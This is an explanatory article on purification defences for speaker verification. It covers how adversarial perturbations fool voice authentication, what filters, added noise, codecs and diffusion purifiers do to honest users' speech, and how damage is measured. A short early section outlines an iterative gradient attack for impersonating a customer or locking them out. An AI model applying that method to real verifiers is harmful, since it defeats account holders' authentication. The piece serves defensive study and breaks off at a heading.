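# Purifying speech against adversarial attacks: how much distortion speaker verification can tolerate

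## What is a purification defence, and whom can it harm?

Speaker verification means deciding from a recording whether the speaker is who they claim to be, and a system that does this is called a verifier. Banks use verifiers to authenticate customers, and phone makers use them to unlock devices. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) also lists voice assistants, smart homes and access control in law enforcement.

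An attacker can fool a verifier with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a recording computed to make the verifier decide wrongly. A purification defence places a processing step, the purifier, in front of the verifier to remove such changes. The purifier processes every recording, so it also alters the speech of legitimate users. If it alters their speech enough, the verifier stops recognising them.

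### From recording to decision

When a bank customer enrols in speaker verification, she records a few sentences. The verifier turns them into a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes her voice, and the bank stores it. When she later phones the bank, she gives her name and speaks.

The verifier first converts the new recording into acoustic features by cutting it into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy in several dozen frequency bands within each one. The verifier in *Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) uses 64 bands and 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. A neural network then condenses the features into a second embedding, which is the same length as the stored one however long the customer talks. The verifier scores how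 similar the two embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the score exceeds the bank's threshold, the customer gets in.

In a false rejection the verifier rejects the true speaker, and in a false acceptance it accepts someone else. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, treat the two error rates as proxies for user convenience and security. Raising the score threshold for acceptance reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as the invented scores below illustrate. Most of the first row falls between 0.6 and 0.8, which *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) gives as the typical range for two recordings of the same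 person.

| Ten trials of each kind | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Same speaker, no attack | 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.67, 0.65, 0.63, 0.61, 0.52, 0.38 |
| Different speakers, no attack | 0.45, 0.33, 0.29, 0.25, 0.21, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03, −0.02 |
| Same speaker, attacked | 0.55, 0.44, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.17, 0.13, 0.09, 0.02, −0.05 |
| Different speakers, attacked | 0.82, 0.77, 0.73, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59, 0.53, 0.47, 0.36, 0.24 |

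In the first two rows, with a threshold of 0.40, the verifier wrongly rejects one true speaker in ten (the one scoring 0.38) and wrongly accepts one impostor in ten (the one scoring 0.45). At a threshold of 0.55, it accepts no impostors but rejects two true speakers. At 0.30, it accepts every true speaker and two impostors.

To compare verifiers, researchers want one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The most common is the equal error rate (EER), which *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines as the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. In the example, that threshold is 0.40 and the EER is 10%. A lower EER is better, and 0% means that some threshold separates true speakers from impostors perfectly. An EER of 50% is no better than deciding at random (*Anonymizing Speech*, 2023).

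### How a tiny change overturns the decision

An attacker who wants to pass as the customer starts from an ordinary recording of his own voice. For every sample of the waveform he calculates whether nudging it up or down would raise the similarity score against her stored embedding. He nudges each sample slightly in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. Whenever a sample strays further from its original value than a fixed limit, he trims it back. One step of the basic iterative method, the attack that Wu, Kuo and colleagues used, is in simplified form

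x_new = clip( x + α · sign(∇s(x)) )

where x is the current recording, s(x) is its similarity score, ∇s(x) is the gradient (how the score responds to a change in each sample), α is the step size and clip is the trimming. Somebody who wants to lock the customer out of her own account would perturb her recording instead and replace the plus sign with a minus.

The limit keeps the perturbation faint. Researchers express the perturbation's size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation, in decibels. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* that attacks often work at SNRs above 30 decibels, where the speech has more than a thousand times the power of the perturbation.

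In the same work, Bai and colleagues tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network for producing speaker embeddings, on 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech taken from YouTube videos. Half the trials paired two recordings of the same speaker and half paired different speakers. On unattacked speech, the EER was 1.25%, or about 25 errors of each kind in 2,000 trials. They then attacked the system with MI-FGSM, a variant of the procedure above in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. The EER rose to 12.90% after 5 steps, 69.35% (nearly 1,400 errors of each kind) after 50, and 81.20% after 200. Using a more accurate verifier did not help much. The best of the four they tested had an EER of 0.20% on unattacked speech and 57.45% after 50 steps.

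Scores that carry no information give an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing. The rate can reach 69% because attacked scores do carry information, but it is misleading. In the last two rows of the table, the attacker has pushed most true speakers below 0.40 and most impostors above it. At that threshold the verifier rejects eight true speakers in ten and accepts eight impostors in ten, so the EER is 80%. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because the order of the scores has reversed. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) explains a rise from 2.88% to over 70% in the same way. Raising only the impostors' scores can also have this effect if they end up above the true speakers' scores.

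These numbers assume a capable attacker, and what he knows matters as much as how many steps he takes.

- In a white-box attack he knows the verifier's design and parameters and can compute the gradient directly, as in the 50-step attack above.
- In a black-box attack he has no access to the verifier's internals, and works from its responses to repeated queries or from a substitute model of his own.
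- In an adaptive attack he computes the perturbation with knowledge of the purifier as well as the verifier.

Black-box attacks are weaker but far from harmless. A query-based one called FAKEBOB got impostors accepted in 76.60% of attempts in Bai and colleagues' tests, though it needed a louder perturbation, at an average SNR of about 25 decibels. (Some authors draw the lines differently: Kamel and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only "accept" or "reject", and call those who also see scores "grey-box".)

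Kamel and colleagues conclude from their survey that adversarial perturbations often fail when a loudspeaker plays them into a microphone, because the room and the equipment distort the attacker's finely tuned signal. The danger is therefore clearest where the attacker can deliver the file digitally, through an upload, an internet call or a programming interface. Call centres are an ordinary example. Kinnunen and colleagues point out that callers use their own phones, so an attacker can alter the signal somewhere between the microphone and the bank.

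### Where the purifier stands, and what else a defender could do

*The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences into three families: enhancing the model, purifying the input and detecting the attack.

Model enhancement changes the verifier itself, usually through adversarial training, which trains it on attacked speech (recordings with an adversarial perturbation) until it handles them correctly. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found a version of adversarial training to be the best of the defences it compared. But the defender has to generate attacks and retrain for every verifier.

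Detection is meant to identify attacked recordings so that the system can discard them, and it leaves the verifier unchanged. A common test is to purify a recording and measure the change in its similarity score, which tends to be large for attacked recordings and very small for unattacked ones.

Purification passes every recording through a purifier and hands the result to an unchanged verifier, without discarding any recordings. A purifier can, for example, add faint noise, compress and decompress the speech, or regenerate it with a trained model, and a defender can combine these methods. The appeal is largely practical, since the defender can put a purifier in front of a verifier that somebody else built.

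A detector affects honest users only when it mistakes their recordings for attacks. Wu, Kuo and colleagues set theirs to misjudge between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred unattacked recordings, and every recording that passes reaches the verifier unchanged. A purifier processes every recording, because the defender does not know which ones carry a perturbation. If he did, he could simply reject them. Wu, Kuo and colleagues write that purification "inevitably impacts the performance of genuine samples".

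The most direct harm is a false rejection. *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019) notes that even simple random noise can stop a verifier from recognising the owner's voice, and adding random noise is a standard way to purify speech. A less obvious harm is that an ordinary impostor with no technical skill has a better chance of getting in if purification removes some of what distinguishes one voice from another. This harms the account holder even if they never made a call.

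How much these harms matter depends on how rare attacks are. For a bank that takes 100,000 honest calls a day, each extra percentage point of false rejections turns away another 1,000 customers daily, even if no one attacks. Bonastre and colleagues similarly warn that, for replayed and synthetic voices, error rates measured only on attacks are too pessimistic unless one also considers how often attacks occur.

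### Two error rates, and a third thing that is neither

Judging a purifier therefore takes at least two numbers. The unattacked EER is the EER on unattacked speech after purification, which measures what honest users lose. The attacked EER is the EER on attacked speech after purification, which measures how much protection they get in return. A purifier that did nothing would leave the unattacked EER unchanged and the attacked EER as high as the attacker could push it. One that replaced every recording with static would bring both to about 50%. Useful purifiers fall between these extremes, and most have a setting, their purification strength, that controls how much they change the input. In 2023, Wu, Kuo and colleagues compared five kinds of purifier on one verifier and found none that kept the unattacked EER low while also bringing the attacked EER down, because the strong ones hurt honest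 users and the weak ones failed to stop the attack.

Neither number shows how a purifier affects errors at a fixed threshold. The EER uses whichever threshold makes the two errors equal on the speech under test, but a working system has to fix its threshold in advance, as Kinnunen and colleagues stress. Suppose a purifier lowered every score in the first two rows of the table by 0.20. The order of the scores would not change, so the EER would still be 10%, now at a threshold of 0.20. But a bank that kept its old threshold of 0.40 would reject two true speakers in ten instead of one. (A uniform drop of that size is an exaggeration, since detectors of the kind described above work only because unattacked scores move little.) An unchanged EER on unattacked speech is therefore reassuring for honest users only if someone has also checked the threshold on purified speech. *Improving the Adversarial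 Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), for example, avoids part of the problem by setting the threshold on unattacked speech and then counting false acceptances and false rejections under attack at that same threshold.

Neither EER measures how the purified recording sounds to a person, and how speech sounds is not a reliable guide to whether a machine will verify it correctly. Bonastre and colleagues note in a footnote that humans and machines "do not *hear* in the same way". In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the attacked recordings that raised the EER to 69.35% scored 0.986 on STOI, a computed estimate of intelligibility on which 1 is close to the practical maximum. A listener would have followed every word, but the verifier got more than two in three decisions wrong.

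## Why does removing a perturbation also change the speech?

A purifier receives a single waveform. If someone has attacked it, every sample is the sum of a speech value and a perturbation value:

y = x + δ

The purifier receives only the sum y, and countless combinations of speech x and faint perturbation δ add up to the same y. It therefore has to estimate either x or δ, and can then get the other by subtraction. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) mentions one earlier method that estimates δ directly with a trained network. Most purifiers leave the estimate implicit, but all of them depend on one, and any error in it ends up in the purified speech.

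### Why exact separation fails

An adversarial perturbation is hard to remove without changing the speech. The attacker shapes it to change the band energies that the verifier measures, so much of it occurs at the same times and frequencies as the voice. Mains hum, by contrast, is confined to 50 or 60 hertz, and a narrow filter can remove it with little effect on the speech.

A purifier that removed every difference smaller than the attacker's limit would give the same output for every recording. A long enough series of changes, each smaller than the limit, can turn one person's recording into another's, and the output would stay the same at each step. A useful purifier must therefore let some changes this small affect its output, and those it suppresses will include some that occur in genuine speech.

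Information theory has a more general statement of the loss. Let S be the speaker, Y the recording that arrives and Z the purifier's output. The purifier computes Z from Y, perhaps with some random noise of its own, so Z can depend on the speaker only through Y. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve the evidence about who is speaking, or lose some of it, but cannot add any. A purifier built on a neural network is no exception. Its training supplies knowledge of speech in general and nothing about who made this particular call. (A purifier that also received the customer's enrolment recording would be a different case, because Z would then draw on a second source.)

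But the inequality limits the best possible verifier, and the bank has a fixed, imperfect one. An attacked recording still contains ample evidence of who is speaking, but the verifier scores it wrongly. Random noise can only remove information, yet it cut the attacked EER from 69.35% to 3.80% when Bai, Chen and colleagues added it to the recordings from their 50-step attack. Unattacked speech could benefit in the same way. For example, a purifier that removed traffic noise from a phone call might help a verifier trained on quieter recordings. The theorem therefore allows purification to help honest users, but only by correcting a weakness of the verifier, and a good verifier has few weaknesses on ordinary speech. Every purifier in that 2026 comparison raised the unattacked EER at least slightly.

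The kind of damage a purifier does to speech depends on how it works. Bai, Zhang and Li distinguish preprocessing methods, which apply a fixed rule and need no training data, from reconstruction methods, which rebuild the speech or its acoustic features with a trained model.

### Filters and quantisation lose detail

The simplest smoothing filter replaces each sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours. At 16,000 samples per second, it multiplies a tone of frequency f by

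(1 + 2 cos(2πf / 16,000)) / 3

At 1 kHz the factor is 0.95, a loss of less than half a decibel. At 4 kHz the cosine is 0, so the factor is one third and the loss is about 9.5 decibels. At 5,333 Hz one cycle lasts three samples, which always average to zero, so the filter removes the tone completely. Above that frequency the loss shrinks again, reaching 9.5 decibels at 8 kHz. Consonants such as "s" have much of their energy in the upper part of this range.

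The filter scales speech and perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, so the ratio between them is unchanged at any frequency that survives. It helps only if the perturbation has a larger share of its power than the speech does in the regions that the filter cuts. Many verifiers also cancel the filter's effect. The one that Bai, Zhang and Li tested normalises its log-energy features, which includes subtracting each band's average over the recording, and a fixed filter mostly shifts that average. Their mean filter so did little harm to honest users and barely weakened the attack, lowering the attacked EER from 91.7% to 88.9%.

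A median filter replaces each sample with the middle value in its window. From 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12 it keeps 0.12, so it flattens a brief peak whether the attacker or the speaker produced it. This can do far more damage. Bai, Zhang and Li measured it with SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, which expresses in decibels how closely a waveform matches a reference once loudness is ignored. After median filtering the value was −16.4 decibels: the part of the output that did not match the reference had over 40 times the power of the part that did. (A window of three samples would not do that, so theirs was presumably wider.)

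The demonstration page of *WAVEPURIFIER*, a purifier for speech recognition, lists some other fixed rules. One reduces the recording to 2 kHz and then restores the original rate. If 2 kHz is the sampling rate, this removes everything above 1 kHz. Another, linear predictive coding, describes each short stretch of speech with a tenth-order filter, which captures the broad resonances of the vocal tract but little of the detail around them.

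The same page lists quantisation to 8 bits, which rounds every sample to one of 256 levels. Suppose a recording has samples on a scale from −1 to 1 and an RMS (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05. An attacker adds a perturbation at an SNR of 35 decibels, so its RMS amplitude is about 0.0009, while the levels are 0.0078 apart. Rounding removes the perturbation from most samples, but about one sample in nine lies close enough to a rounding boundary for the perturbation to push it to the next level, a change of the full 0.0078. On average the perturbation survives, though the rounding error is about 8 decibels stronger. Rounding also silences any passage quieter than half the spacing between levels, such as a breath or the tail of a word.

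### Added noise masks what it does not remove

Adding random noise leaves the whole perturbation in place. The noise works by being louder than the perturbation and by disrupting the coordinated pattern of small changes that the attack depends on.

Noise added to mask an adversarial perturbation has to be much louder than the perturbation. In tests by Bai, Chen and colleagues, the attacked recordings had a scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) of 34.70 decibels. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 12.42 decibels, which means the distortion had roughly 170 times as much power as the distortion from the attack alone.

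This kind of noise typically damages speech by masking it. The noise has equal power at all frequencies, whereas speech is strongest at low ones, so the faint upper frequencies disappear first. Suppose that in one high band a customer's voice is 10 decibels weaker than the noise, and an impostor's voice is 6 decibels stronger than hers. On clean recordings, the verifier's log-energy feature for that band differs by 6 decibels between the two speakers. Adding the noise reduces the difference to about 1 decibel, because the noise supplies most of the energy in both cases. Bai, Chen and colleagues show the effect in a plot of these features, where a high-frequency component of the original almost vanishes under all but one of the purifiers they compare.

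### Codecs and vocoders rebuild speech from a summary

A conventional lossy codec such as MP3 divides a recording into short frames, measures the frequencies in each, and uses most of its bits for the components that listeners are most likely to notice. It stores the others coarsely or drops them. An attacker wants a perturbation that nobody hears, so part of it falls among the components that the codec drops. Those components can also include some of the evidence that a verifier uses.

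In a neural codec, learned components do this work:

1. An encoder network turns each frame into a list of numbers.
2. A quantiser replaces the list with the nearest entries from learned tables, called codebooks.
3. A decoder network generates a new waveform from those entries.

The second step can remove the perturbation. If the attacked and unattacked versions of a frame map to the same entries, the decoder produces the same sound for both. Two similar voices that map to the same entries also come out more alike than they went in. Both happen more often when the codec has fewer bits. A codec that stores 50 frames per second, each as eight 10-bit entries, loses any information that does not fit in 4,000 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for the original 16-bit samples at 16 kHz.

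The decoder then fills the gaps with plausible sound, so the output can sound pleasant even though its waveform has changed. Bai, Chen and colleagues tested SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec, on attacked speech and measured an SI-SDR of −1.35 decibels, which means the mismatched part of the output had more energy than the matching part. But the output scored 1.99 on PESQ, a computed estimate of how good speech sounds, while recordings with added noise scored 1.44.

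A vocoder starts from an even more explicit summary, usually a mel spectrogram, whose band energies are much like a verifier's acoustic features. With 80 bands and a new window every 10 milliseconds, each 160 new samples become 80 numbers. Those numbers leave out phase (where each component is in its cycle) and the finer structure within each band, so the vocoder has to generate both anew. The result can still sound good to listeners, who gave DiffWave, a model that can serve as a vocoder, a quality rating of 4.44, level with a strong earlier system (Kong, Ping and colleagues, *DiffWave*, 2020).

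The vocoder's input resembles the verifier's features, which limits its use as a purifier. A perturbation that changes the band energies in that input can carry through to the new waveform. The vocoder reliably removes only the part of the attack that depended on exact phase, and it removes the speaker's own phase as well.

### Diffusion purifiers add noise and then regenerate

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. During training, a program adds random noise of many different strengths to clean recordings, and the network learns to predict the noise. To purify a recording, the defender first runs the forward process, which adds noise, and then the reverse process, in which the network removes noise step by step. The forward process has a closed formula:

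x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x is the incoming recording, perturbation included, and e is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number of steps t sets the purification strength. Each step i has a small variance β_i, fixed in advance by a schedule, and a_t is the product of (1 − β_i) over all steps up to t. As t grows, a_t falls from 1 towards 0, so the recording fades and the noise comes to dominate.

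If a schedule's first variance is 0.0001, then after one step a_1 is 0.9999 and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01. The example recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, so its SNR after that step is 20 · log₁₀(0.05 / 0.01), or about 14 decibels.

The noise added at later steps depends on the schedule. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought diffusion purification to audio with AudioPure, which uses a pretrained 200-step DiffWave model. The paper gives a linear schedule from 0.0001 to 0.02 for a companion model that works on spectrograms. If the waveform model uses the same schedule, the left half of the table shows the noise added by its first three steps. The right half shows the noise for the 50-step schedule, from 0.0001 to 0.05, that Bai, Chen and colleagues used for their own purifier.

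| Steps | Noise s.d., 200-step schedule | SNR | Noise s.d., 50-step schedule | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 14.0 dB | 0.010 | 14.0 dB |
| 2 | 0.017 | 9.2 dB | 0.035 | 3.1 dB |
| 3 | 0.024 | 6.2 dB | 0.058 | −1.3 dB |

"Two steps" can therefore mean quite different amounts of noise, so comparing purifiers requires the noise level as well as the step count. The first row, at least, can be checked against measurements. When Bai, Chen and colleagues ran AudioPure's released model for one step, the output had an SI-SDR of 12.49 decibels, almost the same as the 12.42 they got by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

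That match also shows the first kind of damage, residual noise. If the reverse process had removed most of the noise, its output should have been much closer to the original than the noisy recording was. A likely reason is that, in AudioPure's published equations, the last reverse step subtracts the predicted noise and then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.0001, as much as the single forward step had added. The training data may also matter, since Wu, Wang and colleagues worked with recordings of single spoken digits, not with speech like VoxCeleb's.

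Wu, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that applying the image method to audio unchanged left enough noise in the purified audio to hurt classification. Image models work with either of two settings for the fresh noise added at each reverse step, but DiffWave was trained with the smaller one, and the larger one made its output audibly noisy.

The second kind of damage is regenerated detail. Once noise has covered a faint sound, the network can only replace it with something typical of its training speech. *WaveGrad* (2020), which describes a system for generating speech, reports that too much noise in the schedule can leave a model unable to recover low-amplitude detail. The model can also change background sounds. In the audio samples on the page *Sound demos for "DiffWave"*, it removes noises such as a running tap, although its training involved only white noise. If an honest caller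 stood beside a running tap, the model would remove that sound from the recording, which might help or hurt the verifier.

Bai, Zhang and Li's purifier, DAP, shows both kinds of damage. Its output was no closer to the reference waveform than a recording with added noise (an SI-SDR of 11.5 decibels against 12.6), but its PESQ score was twice as high. The network had replaced much of the noise with speech-like sound without restoring the original samples. When five listeners compared 50 purified recordings with the originals, they heard no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

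How DAP uses the forward process is not entirely clear. The 2023 paper describes adding noise first, but the 2026 paper by Bai, Chen and colleagues, which shares all three of the earlier paper's authors, says that DAP runs the reverse process directly on the incoming recording and that this gives better audio quality.

### What the DiffPure theorem establishes

The usual theoretical case for diffusion purification comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They worked on images and called their method DiffPure. Their first theorem compares the distribution of clean inputs, p, with the distribution of attacked inputs, q, as the forward process adds noise to both. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and larger when samples from them are easier to tell apart:

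∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

As noise is added, the divergence between the attacked and clean distributions gradually decreases, unless they are already equal. The proof assumes that both distributions have smooth densities that fall off quickly at extreme values. *LoRID* (2024) derives the same decrease for a process with separate steps by splitting the divergence before a step into the divergence after it and a nonnegative remainder.

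By the data-processing inequality, applying the same random processing to two sources cannot make them easier to distinguish. The proof does not require q to be a distribution of attacked inputs. If p is the distribution of the customer's recordings and q is that of an impostor's, the same noise brings those closer together too. The inequality therefore guarantees that both the perturbation and the differences between speakers' voices fade, but it does not determine which fades faster.

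A second theorem limits how far the purified result x̂ can be from the clean original x. Written in terms of a_t, it states that with a chosen probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √((1 − a_t) / a_t) · C + ½ ln(1 / a_t) · C_s

The distance on the left is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all samples. C depends on the number of samples and the chosen probability. C_s comes from assuming that the score, which determines the direction of denoising, never exceeds a fixed size. Both terms after ‖δ‖ grow with every step.

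For the three-second recording, the distance between the speech and complete silence is about 11, and the perturbation's length is 0.2. At 99% probability, the middle term is 3.1 after one step of the 200-step schedule and 7.7 after three, excluding the last term. The bound is smallest with no purification, when x̂ is the attacked recording. *DiffSmooth* (2023) halves one of the constants by omitting the forward noise. *ADBM* (2024) modifies the diffusion process and obtains a bound that shrinks to zero with the training error, which, according to the paper, DiffPure cannot guarantee.

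Nie and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot", with enough noise to remove the perturbation but not enough to destroy the content. Wu, Wang and colleagues' experiments on recognising spoken digits are consistent with this. Against perturbations of at most 0.002 per sample, AudioPure got 94% of attacked digits right with one step, 89% with three and 67% with ten. Against perturbations eight times larger, it got none right with one step, and its best result was 69%, with five steps.

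The theorems do not show where the best trade-off lies for a verifier. The first gives the direction of a change but not its rate, and it applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee a result for a particular customer's call. The second measures distance between waveforms, which does not determine the similarity score, because two changes of equal size can move a speaker embedding by very different amounts. This is why adversarial perturbations exist. Digit recognition also tolerates more distortion, since a recogniser only has to tell "seven" from nine other words, while a verifier depends on fine differences between people saying the same thing.

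### What the randomness contributes

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also concerns images, describes the precise mechanism of diffusion purification as still unclear and sets out two earlier hypotheses. The first is that purification moves an attacked input closer to its clean original, which shrinks the perturbation. For speech, the evidence is against this. Bai, Chen and colleagues tested eight purifiers on attacked recordings with an SI-SDR of 34.70 decibels, and the highest SI-SDR after purification was 21.14 decibels. All eight moved the recordings further from the originals, yet brought the attacked EER below 10%.

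The second hypothesis is that purified inputs, as a group, come to resemble clean inputs, and that closer resemblance brings more robustness. This differs from the DiffPure theorem, which compares attacked and clean inputs after equal noise has been added to both. The hypothesis compares purified inputs with unprocessed clean ones. Heavy noise can make the noisy attacked and clean inputs more alike while leaving the purified inputs less like clean speech, because of residue and regenerated detail. This may be why AudioPure's attacked EER rose from 3.85% at one step to 7.00% at three, even though the divergence in the theorem fell throughout.

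A formula in *CLIPure* (2025), an image study, makes it possible to estimate how much the noise conceals. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Put the example recording at one centre and its attacked version at the other. The divergence is then about 190 after one step of the 200-step schedule, 63 after two and 32 after three. Those are large values. Even after three steps, an ideal detector that had both waveforms for comparison would misjudge which one lay under the noise less than once in 10,000 attempts. To make it wrong 40% of the time, the noise would need about 60 times the power of the speech. (Across a whole population of recordings, the distributions may overlap more than a single pair does.)

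At the strengths people use, random noise protects a particular verifier without completely hiding the perturbation, because the verifier's mistake depends on a precise pattern that modest noise can disrupt. Bai, Chen and colleagues traced most of AudioPure's benefit to the injected noise. When they left the noise out of the forward formula, so that it only rescaled the recording, the attacked EER did not fall at all. Randomness also makes the attack harder, because the attacker cannot know which noise the purifier will draw and has to find a perturbation that works across many draws.

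## How is damage to purified speech measured?

A purifier can leave noise in a recording, remove detail or fill the gaps with invented detail, and no single number measures all of this damage. Most measures compare the purified recording with a clean one, either sample by sample or through a model of hearing. Others use the purified recording alone or with a transcript of what the speaker said. Only one common measure, the similarity of speaker embeddings, is designed to assess whether the speaker's identity is preserved.

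### The choice of input and reference

Quality scores depend on whether the researchers purified attacked or unattacked speech. Scores on purified attacked speech reflect both the remaining perturbation and the purifier's changes to the voice. An honest customer sends unattacked speech, so only scores on purified unattacked speech show how much purification damages it. Bai, Zhang and Li published quality scores for DAP, their diffusion purifier, on attacked speech only. Bai, Chen and colleagues published both kinds, but they took the attacked recordings from VoxCeleb1 and the unattacked ones from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

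That change of collection can affect SI-SDR more than the attack does. With the same added noise, the attacked VoxCeleb1 recordings had an SI-SDR of 12.42 decibels, while the unattacked LibriSpeech recordings had 14.87. The adversarial perturbation makes up less than 1% of the distortion in the noisy VoxCeleb1 recordings, so nearly all of the gap must come from differences between the recordings, probably because the LibriSpeech audiobooks are louder relative to noise of a fixed level.

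For attacked speech, the reference has to be the original recording from before the attack. If researchers used the incoming recording instead, a purifier that did nothing would get a perfect score. For unattacked speech, the original and incoming recordings are the same. A "clean" VoxCeleb1 recording is one that nobody attacked, but it may still contain traffic, music or room echo. A purifier that removed these sounds would tend to score worse on measures that use the reference, even if the verifier became more accurate. Bai, Zhang and Li also added white noise to their unattacked recordings, at an average SNR of about 40 decibels, to match the noise level of the attacked ones, so their error rates for honest users are based on slightly noisy speech.

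### SNR and SI-SDR compare waveforms

The simplest measure is the SNR. For a purified recording, it counts every difference from the reference as noise:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ s² / Σ (ŝ − s)² )

Here s is the reference, ŝ is the purified recording, and the sums run over all samples. The result is in decibels and has no upper or lower limit. At 0 decibels, the difference between the two recordings has as much power as the reference, and each 10-decibel increase means the difference has one-tenth as much power relative to the reference. An exact copy gives infinity.

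A change of volume counts as damage. If a purifier returned the speech at half its amplitude and otherwise untouched, the SNR would be only 6 decibels. SI-SDR avoids this by first scaling the reference to fit the output:

k = Σ ŝ·s / Σ s²

SI-SDR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ (k·s)² / Σ (ŝ − k·s)² )

For example, suppose the reference has four samples, (2, 1, −2, −1), and the output is (1.1, 0.3, −1.1, −0.3). The products of matching samples add up to 5 and the squares of the reference to 10, so the scale factor k is 0.5. The scaled reference is (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5), with an energy of 2.5. Subtracting it from the output leaves (0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2), with an energy of 0.1. The SI-SDR is 10 · log₁₀(2.5 / 0.1), or 14.0 decibels. The plain SNR is 5.9 decibels, because most of the difference between the reference and the output is the lower volume.

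SI-SDR has no limits either, and an exact copy again gives infinity. Both formulas are computed over the whole recording, so loud vowels dominate the result. If a purifier deletes an "s" that holds 1% of the recording's energy and changes nothing else, the listener may hear a different word, but the SI-SDR is still about 20 decibels. That is better than the 14.87 decibels for audiobooks with added noise.

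### A small delay or phase change can ruin SI-SDR

Suppose a purifier returns the recording one sample late. At 16,000 samples per second that is the time sound takes to travel about 2 centimetres, and nobody would hear it. For a pure tone of frequency f, the delay shifts the phase by θ = 360° · f / 16,000, and the formula above reduces to

SI-SDR = 20 · log₁₀ |cot θ|

| Tone | Phase shift from a one-sample delay | SI-SDR |
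|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 4.5° | 22.1 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 22.5° | 7.7 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 45° | 0 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | 90° | −∞ |

At 4,000 Hz, the delayed tone has no similarity to the original by this measure, although only its timing has changed. Plain SNR has the same weakness.

A program can find and undo a constant delay before scoring, but not a change of phase. If a purifier shifted every frequency component of the speech by 40°, the SI-SDR would be 1.5 decibels. The speech would sound nearly the same, and the output of a verifier that works from band energies would hardly change. Random noise with 70% of the power of the speech would also give 1.5 decibels, but listeners would hear it as a loud hiss.

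Codecs and vocoders routinely change phase, which can lower SI-SDR without harming the speech, so a low SI-SDR on regenerated speech isn't enough to show real damage. In Bai, Chen and colleagues' tests on unattacked speech, SpeechTokenizer had a much lower SI-SDR than added noise (1.42 decibels against 14.87) but a higher PESQ score (2.59 against 1.29). The same was true on attacked speech.

### PESQ models what a listener would notice

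PESQ, short for Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality, predicts the average rating that listeners would give a recording. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, published it in 2001 as Recommendation P.862. The computation has four stages:

1. **Alignment.** The program brings both recordings to the same overall level and filters them to imitate the listener's equipment. It then estimates the delay for each stretch of speech and lines the two recordings up.
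2. **Loudness model.** It cuts them into windows of 32 milliseconds and measures the energy in bands that, like the ear's, are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. It converts the energies into perceived loudness, partly correcting for steady filtering and changes in volume.
3. **Difference.** It subtracts one set of loudness values from the other and treats differences too small to hear as zero. From the rest it computes two totals: D, which covers all audible differences, and A, which gives extra weight to sounds that the output has added.
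4. **Score.** It combines them into a raw score, 4.5 − 0.1·D − 0.0309·A.

The raw score runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The purification papers use a later wideband version, which covers 50 to 7,000 Hz and converts the raw score to the scale of listener ratings:

wideband PESQ = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + e^(3.8224 − 1.3669 · raw))

An exact copy scores 4.64, and the lowest possible score is 1.04. PnP-Gaussian, one of the purifiers Bai, Chen and colleagues compared, scored 1.042 on unattacked speech, so a purifier that did even more damage would get practically the same score.

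PESQ works on energies, so it is less affected by the phase changes that severely lower SI-SDR. It is less reliable when timing is uneven. Beerends, Schmidmer and colleagues, who describe the alignment method of its successor, note that PESQ (P.862) was known to fail when the delay changes several times within an utterance or when the speech is stretched or compressed. A codec or vocoder that altered timing in these ways could score lower on PESQ than listeners would rate it.

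### The ITU has withdrawn PESQ

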